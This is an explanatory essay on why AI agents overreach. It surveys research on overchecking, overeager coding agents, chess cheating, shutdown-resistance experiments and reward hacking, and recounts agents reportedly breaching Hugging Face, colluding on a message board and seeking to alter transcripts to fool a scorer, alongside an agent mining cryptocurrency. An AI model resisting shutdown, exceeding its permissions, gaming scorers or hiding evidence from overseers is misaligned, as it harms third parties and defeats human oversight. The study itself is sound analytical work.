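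This guarantee is only as good as the starting distribution, and *Embedded Agency* (2019) asks where a trustworthy one would come from. It also warns that choosing a smaller fraction may seem to improve performance until the agent suddenly fails. The risk also accumulates over repeated jobs. If the agent floods the workshop in 1% of jobs, the chance of at least one flood in 100 jobs is 63%. Taylor found that ordinary quantilizers do poorly in repeated games and when ordinary actions can have extremely good or bad results. According to *When to use quantilization*, the method is best when some fairly common actions do much better than average. Otherwise, imitating people is usually better.

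MIRI suggests that quantilization may escape Armstrong's objection, because maximising is a good way to satisfice but not necessarily to quantilize. If the starting distribution makes handing over to a maximiser very unlikely, a quantilizer will rarely do it. But programmers routinely write software that maximises things, so a distribution based on human programmers might not make building a maximiser unlikely. *Embedded Agency* similarly notes that a quantilizer has no special reason to build successors that are quantilizers.

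### How much current models check

The closest thing to a measurement of over-checking comes from reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. *Self-Verification Dilemma* (Long, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) examined four open models on mathematics problems, using GPT-5 to label the steps. Between 85% and 95% of rechecks only confirmed earlier work. For Qwen3-8B, rechecks made up a larger share of reflective steps on the easier problem sets.

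These percentages don't prove that the checks were wasteful, because a check that finds an error one time in ten can easily be worth making. There is better evidence of waste from an experiment in which Long and colleagues suppressed the rechecks that past experience suggested were unnecessary. The models used up to 20.3% fewer tokens and were about as accurate.

*Stop When Reasoning Converges* (Min, Vaccarino and colleagues, 2026) found that five open models produced 41% to 52% of their reasoning tokens after first reaching their final answer. But when a model first reaches an answer, that answer might still change. When a crude rule stopped Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking as soon as consecutive trial answers agreed, the model's accuracy fell from 81.7% to 23.2%. The paper's method instead waits until the reasoning is repeating itself and the answer is stable and confident. This reduced token use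 by 26.2% on average across the five models, with no loss of accuracy.

Some checking is excessive. In an example from *Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?* (2025), Phi-4 added up a short list of numbers in 272 tokens. Phi-4-reasoning, a version trained to reason at length, went over the whole sum repeatedly and took 4,837 tokens to reach the same correct total. *APR* (2026) found that models mostly keep their first answers, and that the repetitive checking can continue even when the answer is wrong. If a model checks a sum with the same misunderstanding that produced it, the check adds no new evidence that the sum is right.

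The models in these studies are small by current standards, and their behaviour has several possible explanations. If training doesn't penalise extra tokens, a model has the same reason to continue as the broomstick, but it may also have learned to write "let me check" whether or not it is uncertain.

In *BioBlue*, Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025) asked Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini to keep quantities near a target, or to balance two goals, over 100 steps. The models often behaved sensibly for tens of steps, then began increasing one quantity without limit even though this lowered their score. According to another version of the abstract, apparently a later one, this happened only when there were several objectives, and the models may have been copying their own recent actions. Habit does seem the likelier explanation, since an agent trying to minimise its chance of failure wouldn't overshoot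 a target when overshooting was itself a failure. Both models are old, so the result is weak evidence about current agents.

Agents can also stop too early. In *When May an Agent Stop?* (2026), a comparison system stopped without adequate support in 40 of 66 runs. A system that had to justify stopping with evidence from its own record never stopped without adequate support. This requirement is a practical alternative to certainty because an agent can complete a finite list of evidence. The record could still be wrong, so the broomstick's doubt remains, but it no longer extends the task.

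### Doing more than the request

Yudkowsky's caveat about excessive plans has a close parallel in ordinary computer work. *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) asked agents to tidy a folder that contained two junk files, two project files and the only copy of some passwords for a live system. In one run, Claude Code deleted everything. This was certain to remove the junk, so a test that checked only whether the junk was gone would have passed.

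Across 500 such scenarios and about 7,500 runs, agents exceeded their authority in 0.2% to 27.7% of runs, depending on the model and the software around it. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in 1.1% of runs in OpenHands, which asks before continuing, and in 27.7% in Claude Code. Stating the permitted scope also helped. Removing that statement raised Sonnet 4.6's rate from 3.9% to 15.8% in 76 paired scenarios in Claude Code. The effect may be smaller in general, because for GLM-4.6 it was 17.1 percentage points in the paired scenarios but 2.6 in a more varied set.

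*Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (Lim and Neo, 2026) tested an even simpler request. A simulated user continued 100 real coding sessions by asking only "how" and "why" questions. According to an AI judge, Kimi K3 edited files in 31 sessions, DeepSeek V4 Pro in 15 and GPT-5.6 Terra in 6. In a small check, a human agreed with only about 55% of the judge's positive verdicts, after weighting, mostly because the judge counted harmless changes to comments and notes. Across all the study's tests, overreach averaged only about 1.5 on a scale from 1 to 10.

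The agents that made these edits seem to have treated a question as a request for the work it described. When one user asked how feasible a change would be, DeepSeek V4 Pro made the change and replied, "It's fully feasible — I've implemented it locally." Doubt about success can't easily explain these edits, because the agents could have answered the questions without editing anything.

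## When the surroundings must be changed or protected

An agent that has only been asked a question has no good reason to edit files. But many tasks require an agent to change its surroundings, and one necessary change often leads to another. Some tasks also depend on something staying as it is, such as a computer that has to keep running until the work is finished.

### A chain of preconditions

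Suppose a developer asks an agent to run one test in a software project and report whether it passes. The agent may run programs, write to the project's folder and download software from an approved list. It tries the test, finds that a library (a package of ready-made code) is missing, and works backwards to find what it must do before the test can run.

| Step | What the agent lacks | Has the developer allowed this step? |
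|---|---|---|
| Run the test | A library that the test uses | Yes |
| Install the library | An installer program | Yes, if the library is on the approved list |
| Put the installer in the system folder | Permission to write to that folder, which everyone on the machine shares | No |
| Get that permission | An administrator's password | No |

The chain goes beyond what the developer allowed when it reaches the system folder. That step looks normal to the agent, which needs the installer just as it needed the library. If the agent checks only whether each step is necessary for the one before, it will go on to look for the password. To notice the boundary, it has to check each step against its permissions.

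An agent that reaches the boundary may still be able to complete the task. Many installers can also run from a project's own folder. In that case the password isn't a landmark, because the agent needed it only for the first route it found. If the system folder is the only option, the task is infeasible as the developer set it, and the agent should report which permission is missing.

Developers rarely state their permissions this clearly. For instance, it may be unclear whether a request to run a test includes permission to download a library. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025) gives this kind of download as an example of agents pursuing helpful interim aims without instruction. Most developers would probably welcome the download on their own laptop but be less happy about it on a clinic's booking server, where a new version of a shared library might break the booking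 program.

Chains like this at least tend to end. Each step requires one definite thing, and the agent can stop working backwards when it reaches something it already has. The subgoal may leave open how the agent gets the library, but the amount is limited because one copy is enough.

Sometimes a precondition is already true and has to stay true. Suppose the test takes three hours, the agent is ready to start at three o'clock, and the administrator restarts the machine every day at five. Planning researchers call an action that would undo a needed condition a "threat," and a planner can often avoid one by reordering the steps. Here the agent can start the test after the restart and leave the schedule alone. It has a reason to block the restart only if waiting would take too long, perhaps because the developer wants the answer by seven.

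In Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues' training-run task, the agent can also protect its work legitimately by exporting the model or requesting an extension before the shutdown.

### Setting up a machine

In some tasks, the user wants the machine changed. In *SetupBench*, Arora, Jang and Zilouchian Moghaddam (2025) gave the coding agent OpenHands 93 such tasks. Starting from a bare Linux system, the agent had to install packages, resolve conflicts between them, prepare databases and configure background services. A fixed command then checked the result.

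Success rates ranged from 38.9% to 57.4% for setting up code repositories and from 20.0% to 53.3% for configuring local databases. Between 38% and 89% of the agent's actions were unnecessary compared with what an optimal human would do. The agent also sometimes obeyed limits it had made up. Success rates were even lower on an earlier benchmark, *EnvBench* (2025), where the best method configured 29.47% of 665 repositories for the Java platform and 6.69% of 329 Python repositories.

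*DeployBench* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) is a harder test, with 51 tasks. In each, an agent receives a research paper, its code and a fresh cloud machine, and has to prepare the machine to run one of the paper's experiments. Twenty-two tasks need a graphics processor, for which the machine has no drivers. Five require the agent to build a custom operating-system kernel and start it in a virtual machine. Wang and colleagues wrote set-up scripts that complete all 51 tasks, so every task can be done, but only by an agent that modifies the machine. The best of five models, GPT-5.3-Codex, completed 51.0% of the tasks, and the weakest, GPT-5.4-Mini, completed 7.8%.

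One task used a program from 2011 that depended on features modern libraries no longer have. GPT-5.3-Codex wrote a 52-line compatibility file, changed eight other source files and got the program working. GPT-5.4-Mini tried simpler substitutions, then stopped and reported that the job was only partly done. GPT-5.3-Codex's changes were legitimate because the machine existed only for this job and the agent had been told to make the experiment run. On somebody's live system, making such extensive changes to get one program running could easily be overreach.

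The agents in *DeployBench* more often did too little. Of the 181 failed runs, 102 ended because the agent decided to stop, and the agent reported success in 60 of those. Many of these agents had checked something easier than the actual experiment. In one run, GPT-5.3-Codex tested the paper's method on a toy model and never installed a library that the real experiment needed.

Training agents to be generally reluctant to change things might therefore protect the clinic's server, but would probably make them worse at jobs like these. It would be more useful to know which changes a particular task gives an agent reason to make.

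### Which variables an agent has a reason to control

Causal influence diagrams help answer that question. Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, define them as networks of variables joined by arrows that never form a loop. Some variables are decisions, some are utilities (which the agent tries to maximise), and the rest describe the world. An arrow means one variable directly affects another. An arrow from a variable to a decision means the agent can observe that variable before deciding.

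The three-hour test gives a small example:

- maintenance calendar → scheduled restart → actual restart → test finishes → utility
- decision → test finishes
- decision → actual restart
- decision → colleague's work slows down

The utility is 1 if the test finishes and 0 otherwise. The agent starts the test and either allows the restart or blocks it.

Everitt and colleagues proved that an optimal agent can have an incentive to control a variable only if a path of arrows runs from its decision, through that variable, to its utility. The actual restart lies on such a path. The scheduled restart doesn't, because the agent's decision can't affect it. The colleague's work doesn't either, because no arrow leads from it to the utility. The agent might still slow the colleague down, but only as a side effect.

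Now suppose that a restart would interrupt the test with probability 0.2 if the agent left it alone. Expected utility is then 0.8 for leaving it alone and 1 for blocking it, so the best decision is to block it. To confirm that the gain comes through the restart, keep everything else as it is under the best decision, but let the restart happen as it would have if the agent had left it alone. Expected utility falls from 1 to 0.8. In symbols, an agent that observes o has an incentive to control X if, for every optimal policy, some alternative decision d gives

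E[U(X_d) | o] ≠ E[U | o],

where U(X_d) is the utility when X alone takes the value it would have had under d.

If the agent could see that the next restart was at midnight, leaving the restart alone would also give a utility of 1, and the incentive would disappear even though the arrows were the same. An incentive therefore requires a path, but when there is a path, the numbers determine whether the incentive exists.

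The administrator could cut the path by removing the agent's ability to change the restart, or the developer could cut it by changing what counts as success. Everitt and colleagues illustrate the second remedy with a system that recommends posts and earns reward for clicks. Its choices affect the user's opinions, which affect later clicks, so it may have an incentive to make the user more predictable. They suggest rewarding it instead for the clicks predicted by a separate model of the user's original preferences. Changing the user's opinions then earns no reward, as long as those changes don't affect the predictions.

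A matching criterion applies to observation. Take any variable that the decision can't affect and draw an arrow from it to the decision. Observing the variable can help only if, given the decision and the agent's other observations, it still carries information about the utility that the decision affects. The scheduled restart meets this criterion. The maintenance calendar also meets it if the agent can't see the schedule. If the agent can see the schedule, the calendar adds nothing, because it affects the test only through the schedule.

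This test can't replace calculating the value of information. A diagram of the airport example would leave open whether checking the second road helps, but the journey times show that it doesn't.

The proofs assume that the agent makes a single decision, although choosing a policy for a whole run can count as one. The diagrams don't measure how strong an incentive is, and they are poor at representing causal relationships that change over time. The most serious limitation for an agent on a computer is that whoever draws the diagram has to know which arrows to include. That person may not know everything the agent can do, and a missing arrow can make an unsafe system look safe.

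### Chess with and without the board file

The diagram for a chess program that can only output legal moves has one path: decision → legal move → position → result. If an agent can also edit the board file, its diagram has a second path: decision → board file → position → result. Both aim to win, but only the first program is playing in a closed world.

Early in 2025, Palisade Research tested what models do in the second situation. The study covered seven models (TIME, 2025). They had to win as Black against Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs, and entered their moves through a command line (Fortune, 2025). Some models instead used Stockfish to choose their moves or overwrote the game's files.

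Palisade ran hundreds of chess games with each of two models. OpenAI's o1-preview tried to cheat in 37% of its games and DeepSeek R1 in 11%, according to *Entries Tagged "chess"* on Bruce Schneier's security blog. In one game, o1-preview wrote that its task was to win, "not necessarily to win fairly", and then altered the stored position so that its opponent resigned. The Decoder reports that GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 tried to cheat only after the researchers suggested it.

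The models tried to cheat much more often than they succeeded. In *A Pair of AI Models Purportedly Acquired Consciousness and Cheated at Chess*, López criticises the press coverage and points out that only o1-preview broke the rules and won, in 6% of games.

The instruction to "win against a powerful chess engine" was also ambiguous. Palisade's researchers thought the word "powerful" might have been enough to prompt the cheating. The models had practically no chance of beating Stockfish by legal moves. A model that read the instruction as a puzzle about winning by any means was like the man who suggested a bridge. If it instead took the instruction as a request for a game of chess, it should have played by the rules and accepted the probable loss.

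Summerfield and colleagues criticise research of this kind, including Palisade's chess study, for relying too much on anecdotes and too little on control conditions. Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026), in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, criticise the chess study more narrowly, for using a single toy setting. They built eight other settings, five of which didn't involve coding, and every model they tested exploited flaws in most of them. The behaviour is therefore not unique to chess, although the rates Palisade found apply only to its own set-up.

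*CheatBench* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on chess and Go in a way that avoids some of these problems. The agent starts from a favourable position against another AI model, so it has a realistic chance of winning honestly. A settings file shows how to reach a game engine, and the agent is counted as cheating if it uses the engine, but not if it only finds the file.

Grok 4.7 tried to cheat in all its games, Gemini 3.8 Flash in 93%, GPT-6 Astra in 25% and Claude Fable 5.1 in 2%. Claude Opus 5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro never did. Good behaviour in games is weak evidence of how a model behaves elsewhere, because DeepSeek V4 Pro cheated every time on the creative-writing tasks. The harness also affects how often a model cheats. Muse Spark 1.3 cheated in 50% of games in its maker's harness and 94% in a general-purpose one.

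Phan and colleagues also changed one sentence of another researcher's chess prompt. The original asked agents to beat "current best-in-class chess algorithms", and the new version asked them to demonstrate "chess ability with other players". Cheating fell sharply, even though the chess engine was still on the computer. This is probably because the original wording didn't rule out using an engine, while the new wording implied that the agent should choose its own moves.

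### The coffee robot

The actual restart in the diagram for the three-hour test could just as well be the agent's own off switch. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, makes this argument in *Human Compatible* (2019) with a robot sent to fetch coffee. Because "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead," as he puts it, the robot has a reason to stop people from switching it off.

Even if the robot doesn't fear death and cares only about delivering the coffee, it has a reason to disable its off switch if somebody might use it on the way. The broomstick had the same kind of reason to lock the workshop door.

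Anthony Zador, a neuroscientist, and Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, replied to fears of this kind in *Don't Fear the Terminator*, a 2019 *Scientific American* essay. They argued that humans want to survive and dominate because evolution gave them those drives, and that intelligence doesn't produce such drives by itself. This is a good reply to anyone who expects machines to have human ambitions, but it doesn't answer Russell, whose robot protects itself only so that it can fetch the coffee.

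LeCun answered the coffee argument more directly in an online debate with Russell that year. He pointed out that the robot's reason to protect itself ends once it has delivered the coffee. He also argued that only very foolish designers would give a powerful machine such a goal without safeguards, or without a way to add more when it misbehaved.

The point about delivery is correct for a robot that has only one errand and is certain when it has completed it. But someone may need to stop the robot during the errand, for instance if it is about to run over the cat. In his reply about safeguards, LeCun accepts that the simple goal creates the incentive, and relies on designers to put the right things into the goal. He and Russell therefore disagree mainly about how hard that is.

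In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) argues against assuming that agents will resist shutdown. Staying on may help an agent achieve one goal but conflict with another, such as respecting what people want. Whether it resists then depends on how it weighs its goals, which the coffee argument leaves out. Thorstad adds that arguments about existential risk need the stronger claim that agents would resist shutdown even when their actions were about to cause a catastrophe. Since a catastrophe would prevent many goals from being achieved, that claim needs its own defence.

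Thorstad also examines a theorem by the philosopher Elliott Thornley. It concerns an agent that can leave a shutdown button alone or make someone more or less likely to press it. From six assumptions, Thornley proves that the agent will reliably try to prevent a press if it prefers what it expects to happen when nobody presses the button, and will try to cause one if it prefers what it expects to happen after a press. Five of the assumptions are familiar ones, such as that the agent has consistent preferences and plans ahead. The sixth is that the agent doesn't care whether it has interfered with the button, apart from the effects of interfering.

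Thorstad notes that some natural responses to the theorem reject this sixth assumption. An agent that objected strongly enough to interfering with the button would leave it alone even if it would rather finish its task. LeCun might have had this safeguard in mind, among others, and the theorem shows why someone has to build it in.

### Experiments on shutdown

In 2025, Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade tested whether models would let a computer shut them down in the middle of a task. According to Thorstad, thirteen models had to solve a series of mathematics problems, running a command to get each new one. Partway through, a message warned them that running the command again would shut them down. Schlatter and colleagues counted a model as resisting if it still managed to answer later problems.

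The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs. Telling the models to comply with shutdown requests cut the rate to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4 still resisted in 67% of runs when told that compliance mattered even if it interrupted the task. Telling it that the instruction took priority over "literally any other" cut the rate to 2%.

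Thorstad argues that this is weak evidence for catastrophic risk because the task involved no serious harm, it was the only task in a single study, and most of the resistance came from one model. The last point is true only of the runs that included an instruction to comply. Without that instruction, all three of the strongest models resisted nearly every time.

Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind suspected that the instructions were ambiguous, since the models had been told to solve the problems but not whether shutdown took priority. They built a similar environment and ran Gemini 2.5 Pro 1,000 times under each wording. In 7% of runs with no advance warning about shutdown, the model went straight on to the command that would shut it down. When it was told beforehand that it might receive a shutdown message and should comply, it did so in 84% of runs. When it was also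 told that shutdown took priority and how to carry it out, it complied every time.

Rajamanoharan and Nanda counted anything other than compliance as a failure, including an attempt by the model to submit its answers early or save its work, so the 7% figure doesn't mean that the model sabotaged the shutdown in the other 93% of runs. In a third of those runs, the model wondered in its written reasoning whether the shutdown message was part of the puzzle.

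Rajamanoharan and Nanda then told Gemini that a newer model would replace it and that it would be wiped. It still complied in all 1,000 runs. With the clarified instructions, o3 and o4-mini also complied every time, with and without the threat of replacement. They didn't test Grok 4, the model that had resisted most, so its behaviour may need a further explanation.

These results count against the idea that the models value survival for its own sake, which Schlatter's team hadn't claimed. They fit Russell's argument well, because a model that avoids shutdown to finish its mathematics problems is behaving like the coffee robot. Unlike the robot, the models also give weight to instructions about shutdown, so a clear statement of whether the task or the shutdown takes priority could settle the conflict. But someone has to foresee the conflict to write that statement.

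Rajamanoharan and Nanda also tried removing the conflict. They went back to the original instructions but sent the shutdown request only after the model had submitted its answers. Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3 and o4-mini all complied in every run, as we would expect from LeCun's point about the delivered coffee.

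## How persistence and training widen the search

A task can give an agent a reason to look beyond its permitted means, but how hard and how long the agent looks also depends on its training. Developers have good reasons to train for persistence. *The Rise and Fall of Agent Civilizations* (Patel, 2026) describes OpenAI training a model in May 2026 to keep trying even when a problem feels impossible, as a decades-old mathematical conjecture might. A model that gave up after an hour would be little use on such a problem. But the same model was also given tasks that really were impossible, because OpenAI had accidentally set them up wrong.

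### How a broken task teaches a habit

In reinforcement learning, a developer has a model attempt many tasks, scores the attempts, and adjusts the model to make the behavior in high-scoring attempts more likely. Suppose a model makes 100 attempts at a task that works properly. Sixty succeed honestly, and one succeeds by an unintended route. If both kinds of success get the same score, the unintended route accounts for one of 61 rewarded attempts, so training mostly strengthens honest work.

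Some tasks are broken in a way that makes honest work fail. If one attempt in 100 at such a task again passes by an unintended route, only that attempt earns a reward, so training reinforces only that route. A few broken tasks can therefore have a disproportionate influence.

The longer an agent searches, the more likely it is to try something out of bounds at least once. Suppose the chance of such an attempt is one in a thousand at every step. If the agent can finish the task in 20 steps, the chance of at least one attempt is 2%. If the task is impossible and the agent keeps going for 2,000 steps, the chance is 86%, even though the agent is no more inclined to go out of bounds at any given step. In practice the chance per step probably grows as well, because agents tend to try the permitted routes first. OpenAI found that its agents often turned to more out-of-bounds methods as they worked.

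If training then doubles the chance per step, the figure for the 20-step task rises from 2% to 4%. A habit learned on broken tasks would still be rare on tasks that didn't need it, but more common than before.

OpenAI's report on the Hugging Face incident gives examples from training. On 8 May, an agent had to complete a spreadsheet using files on Google Drive but had no internet access. It reasoned for a long time, then tried and failed to get online through an internal service. Four days later, an agent that needed an inaccessible protein file left a note on the same service, asking any other agent that found the file to upload it. Other agents found notes like this and began adding their own. By 26 May, some of them had reached the internet, partly by using what they had read there.

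Training rewarded some of these detours, such as when an agent changed the time on a social media post. In another task, an agent had to recreate a software library by sending inputs to a hidden copy and studying the outputs. It got hold of the copy, submitted it as its own work and received the reward. Nothing in OpenAI's description suggests that this task was broken, so the agent could presumably have done it honestly.

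OpenAI later reviewed the models' written reasoning to see how such behaviour had changed. Out-of-bounds probing increased over part of one training run that contributed to the model behind most of the July attack. Cheating, which usually meant finding answers on public websites or in old versions of files, also increased. Unauthorised communication between agents stayed about as common, but the more serious cases, such as agents sharing data they weren't meant to, rose sharply.

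These trends fit the loop, but broken tasks may not have caused them. The model was also becoming more capable, so it may have got better at finding routes it would have tried anyway. OpenAI doesn't report training a second copy without the broken tasks, which would be the direct test.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July the same habits led to an attack on another company. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a benchmark that measures whether a model can exploit a given software flaw. An agent proves success by retrieving a "flag", an arbitrary piece of data that the software protects. Under the instructions, the agent had to use only the specified flaw and would fail if it got the flag another way.

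The main outside account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by two researchers from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from the AI safety group Redwood Research. They spent six days at OpenAI with access to about 1,300 transcripts. This was far too many to read themselves, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. METR warns that the model made errors and may have described the agents too charitably.

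From 7 July, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, some of which worked for days. Each was meant to work alone and without open internet access. No model has ever produced a correct answer to 198 of the 898 tasks (22%). ExploitGym's creators estimate that roughly 30% to 40% of the tasks are impossible. OpenAI's version of the benchmark didn't check how an agent obtained its flag, so both figures could be right if some recorded successes came by an unintended route.

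Late on 8 July, one agent concluded that it couldn't do its task, because the program discarded the only output that the flaw affected. It left a message asking other agents for ideas. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on this unofficial message board, and about 700 of them had joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

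OpenAI had wiped an earlier message board on 6 July, so these agents weren't continuing an old conversation. They started two boards independently, about five hours apart. This suggests that they had learned to start message boards, particularly as OpenAI had trained the main model while earlier agents were using them. But many persistent agents stuck on impossible tasks in the same environment might have thought of the idea without having learned it.

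Within hours of starting the main board, the agents had worked out how to produce the flag for any task. They could have submitted these flags and received full marks, but after reading the paper that describes ExploitGym, they believed that the scorer would also check their transcripts and reject any flag they hadn't obtained through the specified flaw. OpenAI hadn't implemented that check. Knowing this would have ended the search, but the agents had no permitted way to find out, and hundreds of them looked for ways around the check.

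| What the agents sought | How they hoped it would help |
|---|---|
| Details of the scorer | To learn what would pass as an honest success |
| Modified versions of the target programs | To turn impossible tasks into possible ones |
| Ways to alter their own transcripts | To hide that they had already seen the flag |
| Internet access and shared tools | To support the other projects |
| Data held by Hugging Face | To find clues about the scorer, or solutions |

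The agents gained access to parts of Hugging Face's production systems and downloaded four private code repositories. METR found no sign that they had discovered a general way to fool the scorer by 13 July, when Hugging Face shut them out. Many of their runs had already ended the day before, apparently because of something outside the agents' control.

The agents often recognised that the attack was out of bounds. One wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." At least one other refused to take part. METR searched all the transcripts and found that at most six agents had considered alerting a human and none had tried. Some thought it wasn't their job, and others saw nobody to tell. An approved way to report a blocker might therefore have helped, as it did with the Gemini models in *Instrumental Choices*, though nobody tested that here.

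### Answers or the scorer

OpenAI writes that the agents tried to cheat by finding solutions online, but METR thinks the attack was mainly an attempt to understand the scorer.

METR had an AI model sort the apparent motives of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. The model could give an agent several motives, and it judged that 97 wanted information about the scorer or access to it, 89 wanted solutions or records of other agents' runs, and 66 wanted shared infrastructure or credentials. When it chose one main motive for each agent, it picked the scorer for about 60 and solutions or other runs for about 30. METR had little time to check this sorting and says these two motives were often hard to tell apart, because records of earlier runs might contain both a solution and clues about scoring.

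METR's explanation seems to fit the attack itself better. Many of the agents were already confident that their tasks were impossible, which would mean there was no solution to steal. The board could also already produce the flags. OpenAI's explanation fits the training period better, when most of the cheating consisted of looking up answers. OpenAI's report also mentions that agents tried to trick the scorer, so the two explanations differ partly in emphasis.

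It still matters because the two aims put different limits on a search. An agent looking for an answer can stop when it has one, but an agent trying to fool a scorer it can't observe has no clear point at which it has learned enough. METR found that agents often had no definite idea how the attack would help them and only hoped to find something interesting. An agent that became one of the attack's coordinators reasoned that even records of failed runs might contain "novel exploration". The assigned task still called for one flag, but the subgoal had become open in both means and amount.

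### Long effort and unusual conditions

Of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, 93% came from the 198 that no model had ever solved. Each of these unsolved tasks was about 47 times as likely to come up as one of the other 700 ((0.93 ÷ 198) ÷ (0.07 ÷ 700) ≈ 47). OpenAI also found that agents allowed to work longer were more likely to join the board.

An agent that runs for days has more time to come across a message board, and an agent with an impossible task is more likely to use all the time it has. The relationship with effort therefore doesn't show that long work changes a model's inclinations. The calculation with 20 and 2,000 steps produced a large difference even though the inclination stayed the same.

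An episode involving another OpenAI model shows the difference between persistence and inclination a little more clearly. Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI's account of the model, which had earlier disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture in geometry. OpenAI asked it to improve a public benchmark for training small language models and to post the results only to the company's Slack. The benchmark's own instructions were to publish results on GitHub, a public website for code. The model spent an hour getting past the restrictions on its environment, then published the results on GitHub. Earlier models had also tried to publish, but gave up when they couldn't. So the inclination was not new, but this model's persistence turned an attempt into a breach. It didn't need to publish on GitHub, because posting to Slack would have completed the task.

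At Hugging Face, the agents also influenced each other. METR identified 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the main attack began. Only about 20% of agents were taking part before one of them made a breakthrough, but over 90% of the 533 soon joined in. Some received assignments from other agents and may have treated them as instructions. OpenAI had trained its models to work together through an official tool, and believes the unofficial collaboration came from that training.

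Conditions were unusual in other ways too. The main model was a research prototype that OpenAI didn't intend to release. OpenAI switched off its cybersecurity safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. It also gave some agents far more reasoning time than its products offer, and used brief, generic instructions. Tens of thousands of agents worked at once, and several could have the same impossible task.

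After the incident, OpenAI built a test to measure how often models compromise infrastructure outside the scope of ExploitGym tasks. When it used the instructions and harness from Codex, its coding product, the rate could fall to less than 1% of the rate under the research set-up. This fits the earlier evidence that clear limits change agents' behaviour, but OpenAI calls the experiments preliminary and gives only the relative rate.

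A low rate per agent can still be a problem when agents share what they find. If the same reduction had applied to the 700 attackers, about seven would have remained. Seven agents could do much less than 700, but the real attack also began with a few agents, and most of the others joined only after those few had found a way in.

### Instrumental convergence, reward hacking or weak security

Mowshowitz described the model that published to GitHub as using "early forms of instrumental convergence" to complete its task. In *OpenAI Model Hacks Into HuggingFace During Cybersecurity Evaluation*, he connects that case to the Hugging Face one and argues that better safeguards won't be enough. He says developers will have to fix the training, which nobody knows how to do.

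The events of May support the comparison with instrumental convergence. Agents working on a spreadsheet, a protein file and a social media post had little in common, yet all of them sought access or information beyond what their tasks supplied. The July attack was much bigger but is weaker evidence. Bostrom's thesis is about agents with very different final goals, whereas the July agents were all trying to satisfy the same scorer, so it isn't surprising that they sought the same things.

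Some of the July agents also volunteered for experiments that could end their own runs, so that others could learn about the scorer. One agreed to stop early, despite having plenty of reasoning time left, because it thought that seeing its flag had left its own prospects "maybe already near zero". This partly fits the argument that the coffee robot has no reason to stay on if it can no longer deliver the coffee. But that argument doesn't explain why the agent would help others with their tasks, which is probably a result of training in collaboration.

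OpenAI calls the behaviour reward hacking. A later update, *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, says that the company first saw the attack mainly as a security issue, but now thinks that models were resorting to misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks. Reward hacking describes the agents' aim of getting a pass they hadn't earned. That description is compatible with instrumental convergence, which helps to explain why the agents sought credentials and other people's computers in pursuit of that aim.

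In *The Hugging Face Incident Is Not an AI Story*, security engineer Horatau (2026) argues that OpenAI took a model trained to find and exploit flaws and tested it in an environment that wasn't built to contain hostile code. That explains why the attack was possible, and better isolation might well have prevented it, but the weak security doesn't explain why so many agents were looking for a way out, or why probing increased during training.

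Higgins (2026), in *Hugging Face and the pitfalls of AI narratives*, goes further and rejects the words "cheating" and "hacking", arguing that the agents were poorly restricted and followed a logical path. The path was logical enough, but many of the agents wrote that it was outside their task, so "cheating" seems fair.

Fernández-Macías (2026), in *The Hugging Face Incident and the Future of Work*, describes the incident as obedience rather than rebellion, because the agents broke out to serve a goal that people had given them. Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* reports a similar distinction by Samuel Hammond, who separates an AI that misbehaves, as here, from a "rogue" one that has escaped its servers and is evading human control. The evidence supports both writers on the source of the goal, but "obedience" is too generous, since the agents ignored clear instructions about how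 to reach it. Omohundro's argument requires only that a machine give too little weight to anything except its goal, even if people chose that goal.

### The agent that mined cryptocurrency

In *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening*, the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, lists unauthorised resource acquisition among the behaviours that recur across recent incidents. An earlier case is harder to explain than the attack on Hugging Face, where the agents at least thought what they acquired might help with their tasks.

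*Let It Flow* (December 2025), a paper by a team affiliated with Alibaba, describes ROME, an agent that writes software and operates computers through a command line. Early one morning during ROME's training, Alibaba Cloud's firewall reported a burst of suspicious traffic from the training servers. The team suspected a faulty setting or an outside attacker. But the alerts kept returning in different runs, and the team compared them with the training records and found that their times matched periods when the agent was using tools and running code.

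The agent had probed the internal network, opened a connection to an outside computer and used graphics processors to mine cryptocurrency. It hadn't been prompted to do any of this, and its tasks didn't require it. The team calls these events "instrumental side effects" of using tools under reinforcement learning. The phrase combines two different explanations, because an instrumental action serves a goal and a side effect doesn't.

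Money is useful for almost any goal, but the mining is hard to explain as instrumental because coins can help with a coding task only if the agent has some way to spend them, and the team describes none. Mining also took processors away from the training. By the test used for the pottery, extra coins had a shadow price of zero, like extra time on a wheel that was already idle.

Training may also have rewarded mining by accident. When an attempt succeeds, training can reinforce actions that contributed nothing to the success. If the agent happened to mine during a few successful attempts, it might have become more likely to mine again.

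The agent may also have been imitating its training material, which included command-line sessions from developer forums and examples of system administration. Given access to powerful processors, it might have reproduced a common use for them. Or it may have followed instructions that somebody had hidden in a file or software package. The records show that the agent issued the commands, which rules out an attacker working without it, but they don't show what prompted them.

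The team does not report how often the mining occurred or any test of its cause. It would help to know whether mining was more common in rewarded attempts and whether it occurred before reinforcement learning began. The destination of the coins might also help identify the cause, since an address from a public example would suggest imitation and an attacker's address would suggest hidden instructions.

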